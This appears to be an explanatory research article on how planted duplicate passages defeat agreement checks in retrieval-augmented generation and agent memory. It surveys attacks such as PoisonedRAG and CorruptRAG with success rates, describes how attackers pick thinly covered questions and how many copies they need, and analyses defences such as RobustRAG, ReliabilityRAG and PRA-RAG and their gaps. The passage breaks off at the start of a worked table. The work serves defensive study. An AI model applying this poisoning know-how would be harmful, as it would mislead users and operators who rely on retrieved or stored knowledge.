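# Planted duplicate sources and the failure of agreement checks on knowledge entries

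## Why does agreement between sources count as evidence, and when does it stop counting?

Many AI systems look things up before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a component called the retriever searches a collection of documents, called the retrieval corpus, for the k passages most relevant to a question (the "top k"). The corpus might be a company's manuals, a copy of Wikipedia or pages from the open web. A language model, called the reader, then writes an answer from the retrieved passages. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages: the outside sources, indexing, retrieval, assembling the passages into a prompt, writing the answer, and delivering and later correcting it.

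Other systems also store what they find. An assistant may write notes to a memory that outlasts the conversation, and an organisation may let software add claims to its knowledge base. A knowledge entry is a claim or passage being considered for storage in either place.

Systems that store knowledge entries can rarely test a claim against the world, so many test it against other text. An agreement check is any rule that accepts a claim because enough passages, sources or stored entries support it. One party can make a false claim pass this check by planting several documents that support it, either in the same words or reworded.

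### Checks before storage and checks before an answer

An agreement check can run at storage time or at answer time. A storage-time check determines whether to admit a knowledge entry. An answer-time check runs when someone asks a question and determines what to do with the passages the retriever returned.

Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, built a storage-time check for AI agents that learn from a stream of tasks. They were concerned with reliability rather than attacks, having found that roughly 12 to 33% of stored entries in four existing systems made later performance worse. The check keeps a running count for each claim. With every batch of new experience, it adds the number of supporting pieces of evidence and subtracts the number of opposing ones. A claim that the agent's own observations directly establish needs a count of 1. A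 claim that generalises beyond those observations stays pending until its count reaches a higher threshold, and the system drops it if the count stays too low for too long.

The answer-time gate in *Cordon-MAS* (2026), a defence against poisoned corpora, checks claims that an earlier auditing step has approved. It treats the evidence as insufficient if a single document supplies all of the support. Because the gate counts documents, two copies of the same document satisfy it if both pass the audit.

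A check made when an entry is stored can wait for more evidence, which a check made when answering a question usually cannot. But a false entry that passes the storage check remains available to every later session. The entry may also sound more certain than its source. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an assistant's stored notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had.

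Most published experiments measure answer-time checks. Xu and colleagues classified 56 papers on defences that appeared up to April 2026. Twelve of the defences act at retrieval, 21 act after it, and 19 control access to confidential material. Only four act on the knowledge base itself, although 42 of the 64 attack papers in the same survey begin by planting content in the corpus. These defence categories cover more than agreement checks. Of the four knowledge-base defences, two concern provenance (records of where content came from) and two trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible, so none is a vote among documents. Any estimate of how well a storage-time agreement check holds up under attack must therefore rely largely on experiments with answer-time checks.

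### What independent agreement is worth

Suppose a yes/no claim has even prior odds (1:1) and each source is right 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. A source then supports the claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. One supporting source therefore raises the odds from 1:1 to 7:3, which is a probability of 70%.

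A second supporting source multiplies the odds by 7/3 again only if the two sources are independent, meaning that, whether the claim is true or false, an error in the first source does not make an error in the second more likely. Five independent supporting sources give (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%. Each source alone is weak evidence, but five separate sources are unlikely to all make the same mistake. If the claim were false, all five would support it 0.24% of the time, compared with 16.8% if it were true.

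Agreement looks even stronger on open-ended questions, where there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a source is right 70% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. It then gives any particular wrong answer only 3% of the time, so each source that gives an answer multiplies the odds of that answer over any given rival by 0.7/0.03, or about 23.

On the yes/no claim, each opposing source divides the odds by 7/3, so only the difference between the numbers of supporters and opponents matters. This gives a justification for the running count in Huang and Ma's system. They modelled it partly on sequential hypothesis testing, which gathers evidence until it passes a set threshold. If every piece of evidence were independent and 70% reliable, a net count of three would correspond to odds of about 13 to 1, but without independence the count can't be converted to odds this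 way.

### What copies are worth

Now suppose four of the five sources copied the first. A copy matches its original with probability 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the copy doesn't change the odds. Five sources with one origin (the place where somebody first produced the claim) therefore give odds of 7/3 to 1, or 70%. A check that counts them as five independent sources gives 98.6%.

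Agreement from a source that partly copies another is weaker evidence than agreement from an independent source, but stronger than agreement from a pure copy. Suppose a second source copies the first 80% of the time and is otherwise independent, with 70% accuracy. Its agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.94/0.86, or about 1.09, compared with 2.33 for a fully independent source of the same accuracy.

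Copies can reverse the verdict as well as inflate confidence. Suppose that two honest, independent sources support the truth and an attacker plants three copies of a false claim. If each document counts as a vote, the false claim wins three to two, with odds of 7/3 to 1 in its favour. Counting the three copies as one vote, because they share an origin, makes the true claim win two to one, with the same odds in its favour.

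Counting origins still gives the planted claim too much weight, because it treats the attacker as a 70% reliable source. Someone who would publish the claim whether or not it was true provides no evidence, so the planted origin should multiply the odds by 1. The two honest sources then bring the odds to 49/9, or about 5.4 to 1, in favor of the truth. If documents are counted instead, the attacker can win the vote by planting one more copy than there are honest documents, and each further copy multiplies the apparent odds of the planted claim by another 7/3.

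The database paper *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives a hypothetical example of this reversal, in which five sources list where five researchers work. Source 1 is always right. Sources 2 and 3 are independent and contain some errors. Source 4 copies Source 3 exactly, and Source 5 copies it with one change.

| Researcher | Source 1 (correct) | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 | Most common value |
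|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suciu | UW | MSR | UW | UW | UWisc | UW (right) |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW | UW (wrong) |
| Balazinska | UW | UW | UW | UW | UW | UW (right) |
| Dalvi | Yahoo! | Yahoo! | UW | UW | UW | UW (wrong) |
| Dong | AT&T | Google | UW | UW | UW | UW (wrong) |

A vote among the first three sources gets four researchers right and ties on Dong. A vote among all five gets three researchers wrong. The rows for Halevy and Dalvi are the three-against-two case above, which can happen without an attacker if two lazy compilers happen to copy a poor source.

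Counting has another defect that is easily confused with this one. In *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) object that majority voting treats all sources as equally reliable. Their example is a web search for the height of Mount Everest, in which the most frequent figure was 29,035 feet and the correct one, 29,029 feet, came from Wikipedia. Truth discovery, the field they survey, estimates which conflicting values are true and how reliable each source is, without labelled answers. Some of its methods also infer which sources copied which. Reliability is separate from independence, though, because ten copies of an excellent encyclopedia are all reliable but share one origin.

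### Condorcet's theorem and shared causes of error

The classical argument for trusting majorities is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out, voters choose between two alternatives, each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and their correctness is independent. A majority then becomes more likely to be right as the (odd) number of voters grows, and the probability approaches 1. Five voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 84% of the time. (The 98.6% above is higher because it concerns the cases in which all five agree.)

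Voters can fail the independence condition without copying or meeting one another. Five reporters who work alone from the same faulty press release will make the same mistake. The press release is a common cause, and common causes usually make errors correlated. The theorem's defenders can repair the premise by requiring independence given the common causes, including the press release. But given a misleading press release, each reporter is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding reporters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. One of its examples of a case where competent judges go wrong is a trial with lying witnesses who seem honest.

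Even if sources are right 70% of the time across all the questions users ask, that figure can be useless for a question that an attacker has targeted with planted copies.

### The effective number of voices

Between full independence and exact copying there is a continuous scale, and statisticians have a standard way to place a group of sources on it. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two sources, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always wrong together). The average of n independent votes, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger by the factor 1 + (n−1)r. To find how many independent votes would give an average with the same variance, divide n by that factor:

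effective number of voices = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

For five sources with r = 0.8, the formula gives 5/4.2, or about 1.2. As n grows, the value approaches 1/r, in this case 1.25, so a thousand more sources of the same kind would barely raise it. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to explain why a language model's majority answer soon stops improving as the model makes more attempts at the same problem. The paper also uses the beta-binomial, a model of correlated votes that can be used to calculate the odds that a unanimous answer is correct. If five sources agree, each is 70% accurate and r = 0.8, the odds are about 2.8 to 1, or 74%, compared with 70% for one source alone.

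Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones.

The formula assumes that all sources are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. It also requires r to be measured among claims with the same truth value. Accurate sources tend to accept true claims and reject false ones, so their verdicts correlate across a mix of true and false claims even when their errors are unrelated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes this point about repeated judgements from language models, where a calculation on the pooled sample would show strong dependence simply because a model was usually right.

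Planted copies badly violate the equal-correlation assumption. In the three-against-two case, the three copies are perfectly correlated with one another and uncorrelated with the two honest sources. Three of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and seven have a correlation of 0, so the average is 0.3 and the effective number of sources is about 2.3. This number fairly measures how much information an equally weighted vote contains, but it does not identify which documents to discount, and the vote still goes to the false claim.

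Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far sources can share errors without copying each other. Nine language models from seven model families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding any number of similar models would raise this to at most about 2.6. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent voters of the same accuracy. Sources with different names and owners can therefore share most of their mistakes, though the figure of 2.2 is specific to those models and that task, and will be different for web documents.

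### Documents, sources and origins

The arithmetic so far depends on distinguishing documents, sources and origins. A document is a single text in the corpus, a source is whoever publishes it, and an origin is where its claim was first produced. If thirty newspapers print one news agency's report, the corpus gains thirty documents from thirty sources with one origin. If one company publishes ten pages about its own product, the corpus gains ten documents from one source, usually with one origin. The odds calculation requires independent origins, and even separate origins can share a misleading cause.

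A retrieval system works from documents. Indexing splits their text into chunks and computes a numerical representation of each, and the retriever ranks the chunks by how well they match the question. A document's web address, if the system keeps it, gives a rough clue to the source, although one party can publish under many addresses. Nothing records where the information originated unless the text cites it, and someone planting a copy has no reason to include that citation.

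Assistants' memories often carry less information about where a claim came from. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) compares defences that act when an assistant writes a memory with defences that act when it reads one. A write-time defence can use the whole turn of conversation and the speaker's name, while a read-time defence has only a short extracted string with no context. The write-time defences in *MemPoison* (2026), a study of attacks on agent memory, have only the candidate record, the channel it came through and the current memory. One of them compares the candidate with a trusted entry already in memory, which tests whether the two are consistent but doesn't show where the candidate's claim came from.

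Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls the planting of several untrusted memory items to fake a consensus "manufactured corroboration". Louck proposes that an untrusted entry should drive a consequential action, such as a payment, only if at least two independent trusted parties confirm the relevant detail or the user freshly authorises that action. A company registry and a bank would count as two such parties, but two copies of a web page would not count at all because web pages are untrusted. The rule depends on correctly labelling the channel each item arrived through. Because it labels every page from the open web "untrusted", it avoids the harder problem of working out how many origins those pages have. A system that uses agreement among such pages as evidence still has to solve that problem.

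## How can a few planted passages become most of what a check sees?

A retriever ranks passages by relevance, so a few planted passages can fill most of the top k, even in a corpus of millions. Nearly all the genuine passages are about something else and rank low for the question. To enter the top k, a planted passage only has to outscore the kth-best genuine passage for that one question. Its author chose the question beforehand and wrote the passage to answer it, whereas an encyclopedia article describes its subject in general and may mention the relevant fact in half a sentence.

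An agreement check that works on retrieved passages compares only what the retriever returns. Suppose a corpus of three million passages contains two that answer a question correctly and three planted ones that give the same false answer. The planted passages are a millionth of the corpus, but if the retriever returns only those five passages, the planted ones are 60% of the evidence.

### PoisonedRAG

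Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) turned this weakness into an attack in *PoisonedRAG*, published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. The attacker picks a target question and a false target answer, and can add a few texts to the corpus but can't read the corpus or query the reader. The attacker also knows nothing about the retriever in the black-box setting, but in the white-box setting has its parameters and can tune the texts against them.

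A planted text must rank among the top k for the target question (the retrieval condition) and must lead a reader given only that text to produce the target answer (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues wrote one part of each text for each condition, then tested the parts separately on Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions with a corpus drawn from Wikipedia. Black-box texts with only the retrieval part took all of the top-five places but produced the target answer 3% of the time. Texts with only the generation part, which contains the false content, took 48% of the places and produced the target answer 69% of the time. Texts with both parts took 96% of the places and produced it 97% of the time.

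On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the false content alone took 99% of the places and succeeded every time. For some questions, then, a plain false statement on the right subject will rank high enough without being tuned for the retriever.

The main experiment planted five texts for each of 100 questions per dataset, with k = 5 and Google's PaLM 2 as the reader. The table gives the black-box results. The success rates include every target question, even those for which the retriever returned no planted text.

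| Dataset | Texts in the corpus | Planted share of the top five | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 100% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8.8 million | 89% | 91% |

Before the attack, the system had answered 70 to 83% of these questions correctly. Across eight readers, black-box success ranged from 88 to 99%. Five texts make up about one in 536,000 of the texts in the smallest corpus. Black-box success was also high, at 94 to 100%, on a larger corpus made by splitting a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages.

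Of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, only 0.3% retrieved a planted text in the black-box setting, and none of the answers changed. An operator who monitors accuracy on ordinary questions would therefore not notice the attack.

Zou and colleagues also tested the attack on fact verification, which is closer to checking a knowledge entry. For each of 100 claims, the reader had to decide whether the retrieved texts supported the claim, refuted it or did not settle it. The black-box attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong verdict on 97% of the claims. A storage-time check that searches the corpus for support has the same problem. The problem may be worse if the attacker also wrote the claim, because the planted passages can then match its wording.

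Later work has reproduced the retrieval results more closely than the success rates. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the black-box attack on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. Planted texts again took 96% of the top five, but the attack succeeded 62% of the time instead of 97%, a difference they attributed to the reader's settings. Across the ten readers they compared, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, success ranged from 54% to 76%. The attack's success depends a good deal on the reader, but the reader doesn't affect which passages are retrieved.

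### How often planted passages form a majority

PoisonedRAG planted as many texts as the retriever returned, so the planted texts could take every place. When fewer texts are planted, a larger share of them must be retrieved to form a majority. Li, Guo and Xu (2027) tested three planted passages per question with k = 5 in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*.

They count the planted passages among the top k retrieved passages and call that number m. A question is exposed if m is at least 1, and it has a retrieved majority if m is more than half of k. With three planted passages and k = 5, a majority requires the retriever to return all three.

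The measurements cover four runs of 1,000 Natural Questions queries, under two set-ups that differ in where the planted passages enter the system. In both, a keyword search, BM25, first draws up a shortlist of 50 passages. A second retriever, Contriever, then compares numerical representations of the question and the passages, and sends the best five to the reader. In the main set-up, the researchers added the three planted passages directly to the finished shortlist, so only Contriever's ranking determined whether they reached the reader. In the other set-up, the researchers indexed the planted passages in the corpus, so each one first had to rank high enough in the keyword search to make the shortlist.

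| | Added to the shortlist | Indexed in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| At least one planted passage in the top five | 94.1% | 76.6% |
| All three in the top five (a retrieved majority) | 52.9% | 19.9% |
| Attack success rate, exposed questions only | 57.6% | 51.3% |

The right-hand column applies to someone who can publish documents but cannot reach inside the system, so 19.9% is the fairer estimate for this pipeline. The keyword search reduced majorities much more than exposure, because a majority needed all three planted passages to get through the search and exposure needed only one.

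Planted passages can take more than 19.9% of the places. Li, Guo and Xu's standard passages were short encyclopedia-style texts with no separate part written for the retriever. PoisonedRAG's texts, also planted in the corpus, took 96% of the places on the same benchmark. That experiment used five texts per question, included a part written for retrieval, and had no keyword search. Because the two experiments differ in all three respects, we can't tell from them which difference matters most.

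The last row of the table shows that an attack on an unprotected reader depends little on planted passages being in the majority. Planted majorities became less than half as common when the passages had to pass the keyword search, yet the attack's success on exposed questions fell by only about six points. Li, Guo and Xu tested this by holding the question and the honest passages fixed and changing only the number of planted ones. The reader gave the attacker's answer 6.4% of the time with no planted passages, 48.4% with one, 54.3% with two and 57.8% with three, so most of the increase came from the first. The number of planted passages matters more for an agreement check, because a single one has no other planted passage to agree with it. The voting rules in the same study did much worse as the number rose from one to three.

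### Does retrieving more passages dilute the copies?

An obvious response is to raise k. Three planted passages can be a majority of five but not of ten. A majority requires 6 planted passages at k = 10, 11 at k = 20 and 26 at k = 50.

Zou and colleagues planted five texts and varied k, the number of texts retrieved. The attack's success rate fell once k exceeded five, but at k = 50, with about a tenth of the retrieved texts planted, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions, down from 99%. Planting more texts raised the rate again. A larger k also increases the computation needed for every answer, since the reader has to process a longer prompt.

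Other experiments found even less benefit from retrieving more passages. With three planted passages, Li, Guo and Xu found that the attack succeeded on 54.3% of exposed questions at k = 5, 52.4% at k = 10 and 51.7% at k = 20. On the original Natural Questions corpus, Zhang, Xin and colleagues found most of the attacks in their benchmark about as effective at k = 30 as at k = 5. Their explanation is that few passages in the corpus contain the correct answer, so the additional places fill up with irrelevant text.

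Suppose that with k = 10 the retriever returns three planted passages, one honest passage that answers the question, and six that don't address it. The planted passages are 30% of the results, but three of the four that give any answer. A check that requires support from most of the retrieved passages would reject the false claim, but it would also reject the true one and most true claims about thinly covered facts. A check that ignores passages with no answer avoids that problem but accepts the false claim by three votes to one. Raising k therefore helps only if the extra passages include honest answers.

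### Is outnumbering the honest passages realistic?

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that planting enough texts to outnumber the honest ones is often impractical, because it takes effort and each additional text increases the risk of detection. The paper's attack, CorruptRAG, plants a single text per question, which states the false answer and discredits the correct one. The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer, which is usually easy to find out.

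With k = 5, CorruptRAG's two variants succeeded on 84 to 98% of target questions across three datasets and four GPT readers. PoisonedRAG's black-box attack, limited to a single text, still succeeded on 52 to 83%.

These results suggest that an attacker can mislead a reader without planting copies, but they are weaker evidence about agreement checks. The *Cordon-MAS* gate requires more than one supporting document, so it would stop a lone CorruptRAG text, however persuasive, unless an honest passage happened to repeat its claim.

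The cost argument is also weaker than it looks. To support it, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the top five passages for 50 Natural Questions queries in a corpus with nothing planted. Most queries had fewer than three relevant passages, and only a few had four. They correctly conclude that PoisonedRAG's five texts outnumber the honest passages, but the same count implies that the attacker needs fewer than five. Two or three copies are enough to outnumber one or two honest passages, if the retriever returns them.

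Anticipating the wording of the search is a more serious practical obstacle for the attacker. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, the planted share of the top five results fell from 96% to 83% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 70% on MS-MARCO, but stayed at 100% on HotpotQA. Success rates fell by 6 to 12 points. An AI agent that wrote its own searches over several steps gave the attacker's answer on 72% of the Natural Questions targets, 58% of those from HotpotQA and 52% of those from MS-MARCO. Zhang, Xin and colleagues also found that attacks were weaker in multi-turn conversations, where the system uses the earlier dialogue to rewrite each question before searching. Rewording reduces exposure to planted passages, but none of these results suggests that it keeps them out entirely.

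### Chunking and reranking

Early experiments mostly used one retriever to rank short, ready-made passages. Many deployed systems also split long documents into chunks and pass the retriever's shortlist to a reranker, a slower model that reorders the list, usually by reading the question and each candidate together.

Chunking and reranking both weaken many existing attacks, according to Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. Chunking can break up a document whose high score depended on its full text. Rerankers favour passages that make sense on their own and contain an answer, so a text tuned to lie close to the question in the retriever's numerical representation may score well at retrieval but drop out afterwards. Nie and colleagues then built an attack that took chunk boundaries and the reranker into account, and it succeeded substantially more often than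 the earlier ones.

The attack in *SilentRetrieval* (2026) placed a planted passage in the top ten results for 84.6% of target questions. A small reranker reduced this to 73.2%, and larger ones to between 68 and 69%. The strongest of these defences combined the small reranker with hybrid retrieval, which typically mixes keyword search with numerical similarity, and still left the rate at 67.3%.

Li, Guo and Xu also replaced Contriever with a stronger ranking model, a reranker applied to the same keyword shortlist. Success on exposed questions fell from 55.8% to 47.0%. The modest drop makes sense because a reranker scores passages by relevance, whether or not they are true, and the planted passages were already short, coherent and direct answers to the question.

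Another 2026 paper, *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, reports the same pattern. Reranking strongly reduced the effect of earlier attacks, but a new attack designed to survive it outperformed those attacks across several datasets and rerankers, and could remain dangerous with only one planted document. Success rates from the simple pipeline are therefore likely to overstate how well an unadapted attack works against a modern system. They are a better guide to what an attacker can achieve by writing passages for the reranker.

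### How thin does honest coverage have to be?

Zhang, Xin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. With nothing planted, most queries on the original Natural Questions corpus retrieved only one correct passage among the top five. The researchers then made a medium and a large expansion of the corpus by adding texts that contained the correct answers, and repeated the attacks. They used the stronger variant of CorruptRAG with several texts per question, whereas the original CorruptRAG paper did not use several.

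| Natural Questions corpus | PoisonedRAG's share of the top five | PoisonedRAG success rate | CorruptRAG success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 62% | 88% |
| Medium expansion | 48% | 11% | 50% |
| Large expansion | 19% | 3% | 20% |

The other four datasets showed the same pattern. Across all five, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62–91% on the original corpora to 11–35% on the medium expansions and 3–11% on the large ones.

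Additional honest passages take places that planted ones would have held, but that explains only part of the decline. On the medium expansion, planted texts still held an average of 2.4 of the five places, yet the attack succeeded only 11% of the time. When Zou and colleagues put exactly two planted texts among five on the original corpus, the black-box attack succeeded 76% of the time. The two experiments used different readers, which accounts for some of the gap. The larger difference is probably in the other three passages, which mostly failed to answer the question in the original corpus and mostly contradicted the attacker in the expanded one.

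Zhang, Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in single-text attacks. Adding correct texts reduced the success rate of the one-text version of PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions from 69% to 14% in their table (1% in their prose). CorruptRAG's success rate fell only from 97% to 80% in one variant and from 95% to 81% in the other, presumably because its text gives the reader a reason to disregard the passages that contradict it.

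When a check counts answers, two retrieved copies of a planted passage are enough to win the count on a typical Natural Questions query, or three if the genuine evidence is a little better. When dozens of relevant passages repeat a fact, the attacker needs many more copies, and they have to outrank most of the genuine passages.

Benchmark averages probably understate the danger, because an attacker can choose a question that few documents answer. Likely candidates are questions about recent events, small companies and minor technical details. Careful editing can also reduce the number of passages that answer a question. A well-kept company manual states each rule only once, so two planted passages are enough to outnumber the real one.

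## What do agreement checks do when most of the agreeing passages are planted?

A plain vote among retrieved passages gives the attacker's answer once the planted passages outnumber the honest ones that agree with each other. Three published defences combine the passages more carefully when the system answers a question. Each has a certificate, a mathematical proof that an attacker can have only a limited effect while the number of planted passages stays below some bound.

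### RobustRAG: one answer from each passage

An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the retrieved passages in one prompt, so one planted passage can change how the model treats the others. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevents this by giving the model one passage at a time and collecting a separate answer for each. It ignores a passage if the model replies that it doesn't know.

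For multiple-choice questions, the system can count the answers. Free-text answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two methods for handling this.

The first method extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards keywords whose count is below a threshold. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage. A planted passage can add only one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word.

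The second method combines probabilities. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a list of probabilities to choose the next token. RobustRAG computes this list separately for each passage, adds up each token's probabilities and takes the token with the highest total. If the leading token is only narrowly ahead, the system can instead use the token the model would have chosen with no passages. A probability can't exceed 1, so each planted passage can add at most 1 to a token's total.

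The certificate is a lower bound on the quality of the answer to one question, for a given number of planted passages. It holds whatever those passages contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows every detail of the system. On a multiple-choice question, planted passages can push the lowest-ranked honest ones out of the top k. If the leading answer among the remaining honest passages still beats the runner-up by more than the number of planted passages, no planted text can change the result. This is possible only if fewer than half of the k passages are planted, and the planted share usually has to be much smaller, because some honest passages give a different answer or none.

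Calculating a certificate requires knowing which passages are honest and what the correct answer is. Researchers have this information for a benchmark, but the operator of a deployed system does not. The operator can therefore use certificates to estimate how often the method is safe across a test set, but not to tell whether a particular answer is safe.

Xiang and colleagues tested the defence on ten passages from Google Search, one of which was planted. Using two open models, they could certify a correct answer for 26 to 36% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 53 to 62% answered correctly when nothing was planted. Actual attacks did less damage than the worst case. A PoisonedRAG text succeeded on 5 to 12% of the queries with the defence and 37 to 38% without it. In another test, on questions about current events, the certified share fell as more passages were planted and reached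 zero at five out of ten.

For short answers, Xiang and colleagues' keyword method keeps a keyword if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers, and never requires more than three appearances. With ten passages, two appearances are always enough, so two planted copies can get a false name into the final prompt. The prompt lists the surviving keywords alphabetically, without their counts, so at that stage a name supported by eight passages looks the same to the model as one supported by two.

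### ReliabilityRAG: the largest consistent set

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, also begin with a separate answer from each passage, but use the answers to choose which passages the reader should see. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, and the system drops passages that don't help.
2. A second model compares every pair of answers. This is a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one statement contradicts another, follows from it or does neither.
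3. The system draws a graph in which each passage is a point and a line joins any two passages whose answers contradict each other. It then finds the largest set of points with no lines between them. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
4. The reader receives all the passages in that set and writes the final answer.

Finding the largest set takes exponential time in general, but with 20 passages there are only about a million subsets to try, which takes milliseconds. The method handles long answers better because the reader model gets whole passages instead of keywords. On a biography-writing task with GPT-4o-mini as the reader and no planted passages, it scored 80 out of 100, compared with 61 for RobustRAG's keyword method.

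The certificate guarantees that the probability of selecting no planted passage approaches 1 as the number of retrieved passages grows, if at most a fifth of them are planted and the NLI model's errors are independent and rare enough. If the NLI model makes no errors and the honest passages never contradict each other, the selected set is exactly the honest passages whenever fewer than half of the retrieved passages are planted.

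The theorem requires the rate of false contradictions between honest answers to be below 1/(2m), where m is the number of honest passages. That limit is 6.25% for ten passages with two planted, and 1.25% for fifty with ten planted. The proof needs a large number of passages, but each added honest passage lowers the limit. Shen and colleagues report that their NLI model is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on one designed to be difficult. Neither figure directly measures the error rates in the theorem, so it is unclear whether a real system would satisfy it.

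ReliabilityRAG also treats a high rank as a sign of reliability. Shen and colleagues justify this for web search because search engines have spent over two decades fighting attempts to manipulate their rankings. The argument is much weaker for a retriever that ranks passages only by relevance, because an attacker can write passages to match the question.

To handle fifty passages, the system draws twenty samples of two passages each, favoring high-ranked passages. It gets an answer from each sample and builds the contradiction graph from those answers. Shen and colleagues found that this version still performed reasonably well with up to 40% of the passages planted, while RobustRAG's accuracy fell much faster. However, they put the planted passages at the bottom of the ranking, where they were less likely to be sampled, and used a cleaned dataset in which every passage was relevant.

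Under the paper's default weights, five planted passages at the top of a ranking of fifty would affect the samples far more than twenty at the bottom. Each passage is 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one above it, so the bottom twenty account for under 4% of the draws, and about 7% of the samples would contain at least one of them. The top five would account for 41% of the draws, and at least one of them would appear in 65% of the samples.

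Experiments with a single corrupted passage point the same way. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on Natural Questions was 68.6% with nothing planted and stayed there when the corrupted passage was ranked fiftieth, but fell to 60.8% when it was ranked first. (The corrupted passage contained hidden instructions to the model, a different attack from a false claim.)

### PRA-RAG: the centre of most subsets

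RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both call the language model once per passage or sample. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids those calls by combining the passages before they reach the language model. It retrieves a few more passages than it needs, eight by default, and forms every group of three, which gives 56 groups. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and joins the three embeddings to represent the group as one point.

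The system then looks for the smallest ball, centred on one of these points, that contains more than half of all the points. It takes the group at the centre and averages its three embeddings, giving more weight to passages closer to the question. The reader works from this average instead of the text. For commercial models that accept only text, Tan and colleagues used another model to turn the average back into words.

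The method needs groups with no planted passage to make up more than half of all groups. With K passages, ε of them planted, and groups of size n, the condition is:

C(K−ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One planted passage among eight leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, which is enough, but two leave only 20. Grouping makes the bound much lower than a simple count would, because each planted passage contaminates every group that includes it, so planting a quarter of the passages contaminates 36 of the 56 groups.

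Larger groups lower the bound further. With twelve passages, groups of three tolerate two planted passages, but groups of four or five tolerate only one. However, Tan and colleagues found that larger groups reduced the certified deviation, their measure of how far an attack could shift the result. An operator who chose larger groups for that reason would have to accept a lower bound on planted passages.

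In the main experiment, the researchers planted 20% of the passages, rounded down to one out of eight. With the defence, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 0 to 9% of the questions across six readers and three datasets. The two readers also tested without a defence gave the attacker's answer on 18 to 48%. These are good results against a single planted passage, but they don't show whether the method can resist several that agree.

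In a smaller experiment with four planted passages among twenty, the attack succeeded at most 3% of the time. That setting falls just outside the paper's condition, because only 560 of the 1,140 possible groups of three are clean. The method can evidently work where its certificate does not apply, at least against PoisonedRAG's texts, whose embeddings differed noticeably from those of the honest passages.

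The certificate guarantees less than those of the other two methods. It limits the angle by which planted passages can move the chosen centre, but does not guarantee a correct answer or a selection free of planted passages. The average certified limit under the PoisonedRAG attack ranged from 0.93 to 1.91 radians, or about 53 to 109 degrees. Two embeddings at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so a limit of this size leaves room for a large change in meaning.

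Tan and colleagues also describe their assumptions inconsistently. In the body of the paper, they write that the guarantee does not depend on honest and planted passages having clearly different embeddings. In an appendix, they write that some separation is necessary, because otherwise nothing anchors the ball to the clean groups. The appendix seems right, because a planted passage could copy an honest one and change only a date. The two embeddings would then be nearly identical, and the centre could easily be a group containing the wrong date.

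### One question, with one, two and three planted passages

Suppose someone asks when a small museum opened, and the correct answer is 1987. With nothing planted, the first two of the top five passages give 1987, the third gives 1989 (the year a new wing opened), and the last two give no date. An attacker then plants passages that give 1992. Each outranks the honest passages and pushes the lowest-ranked of them out of the top five.

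| Planted passages | Answers from single passages | Result of a vote | Largest consistent set | Pairs with no planted passage |
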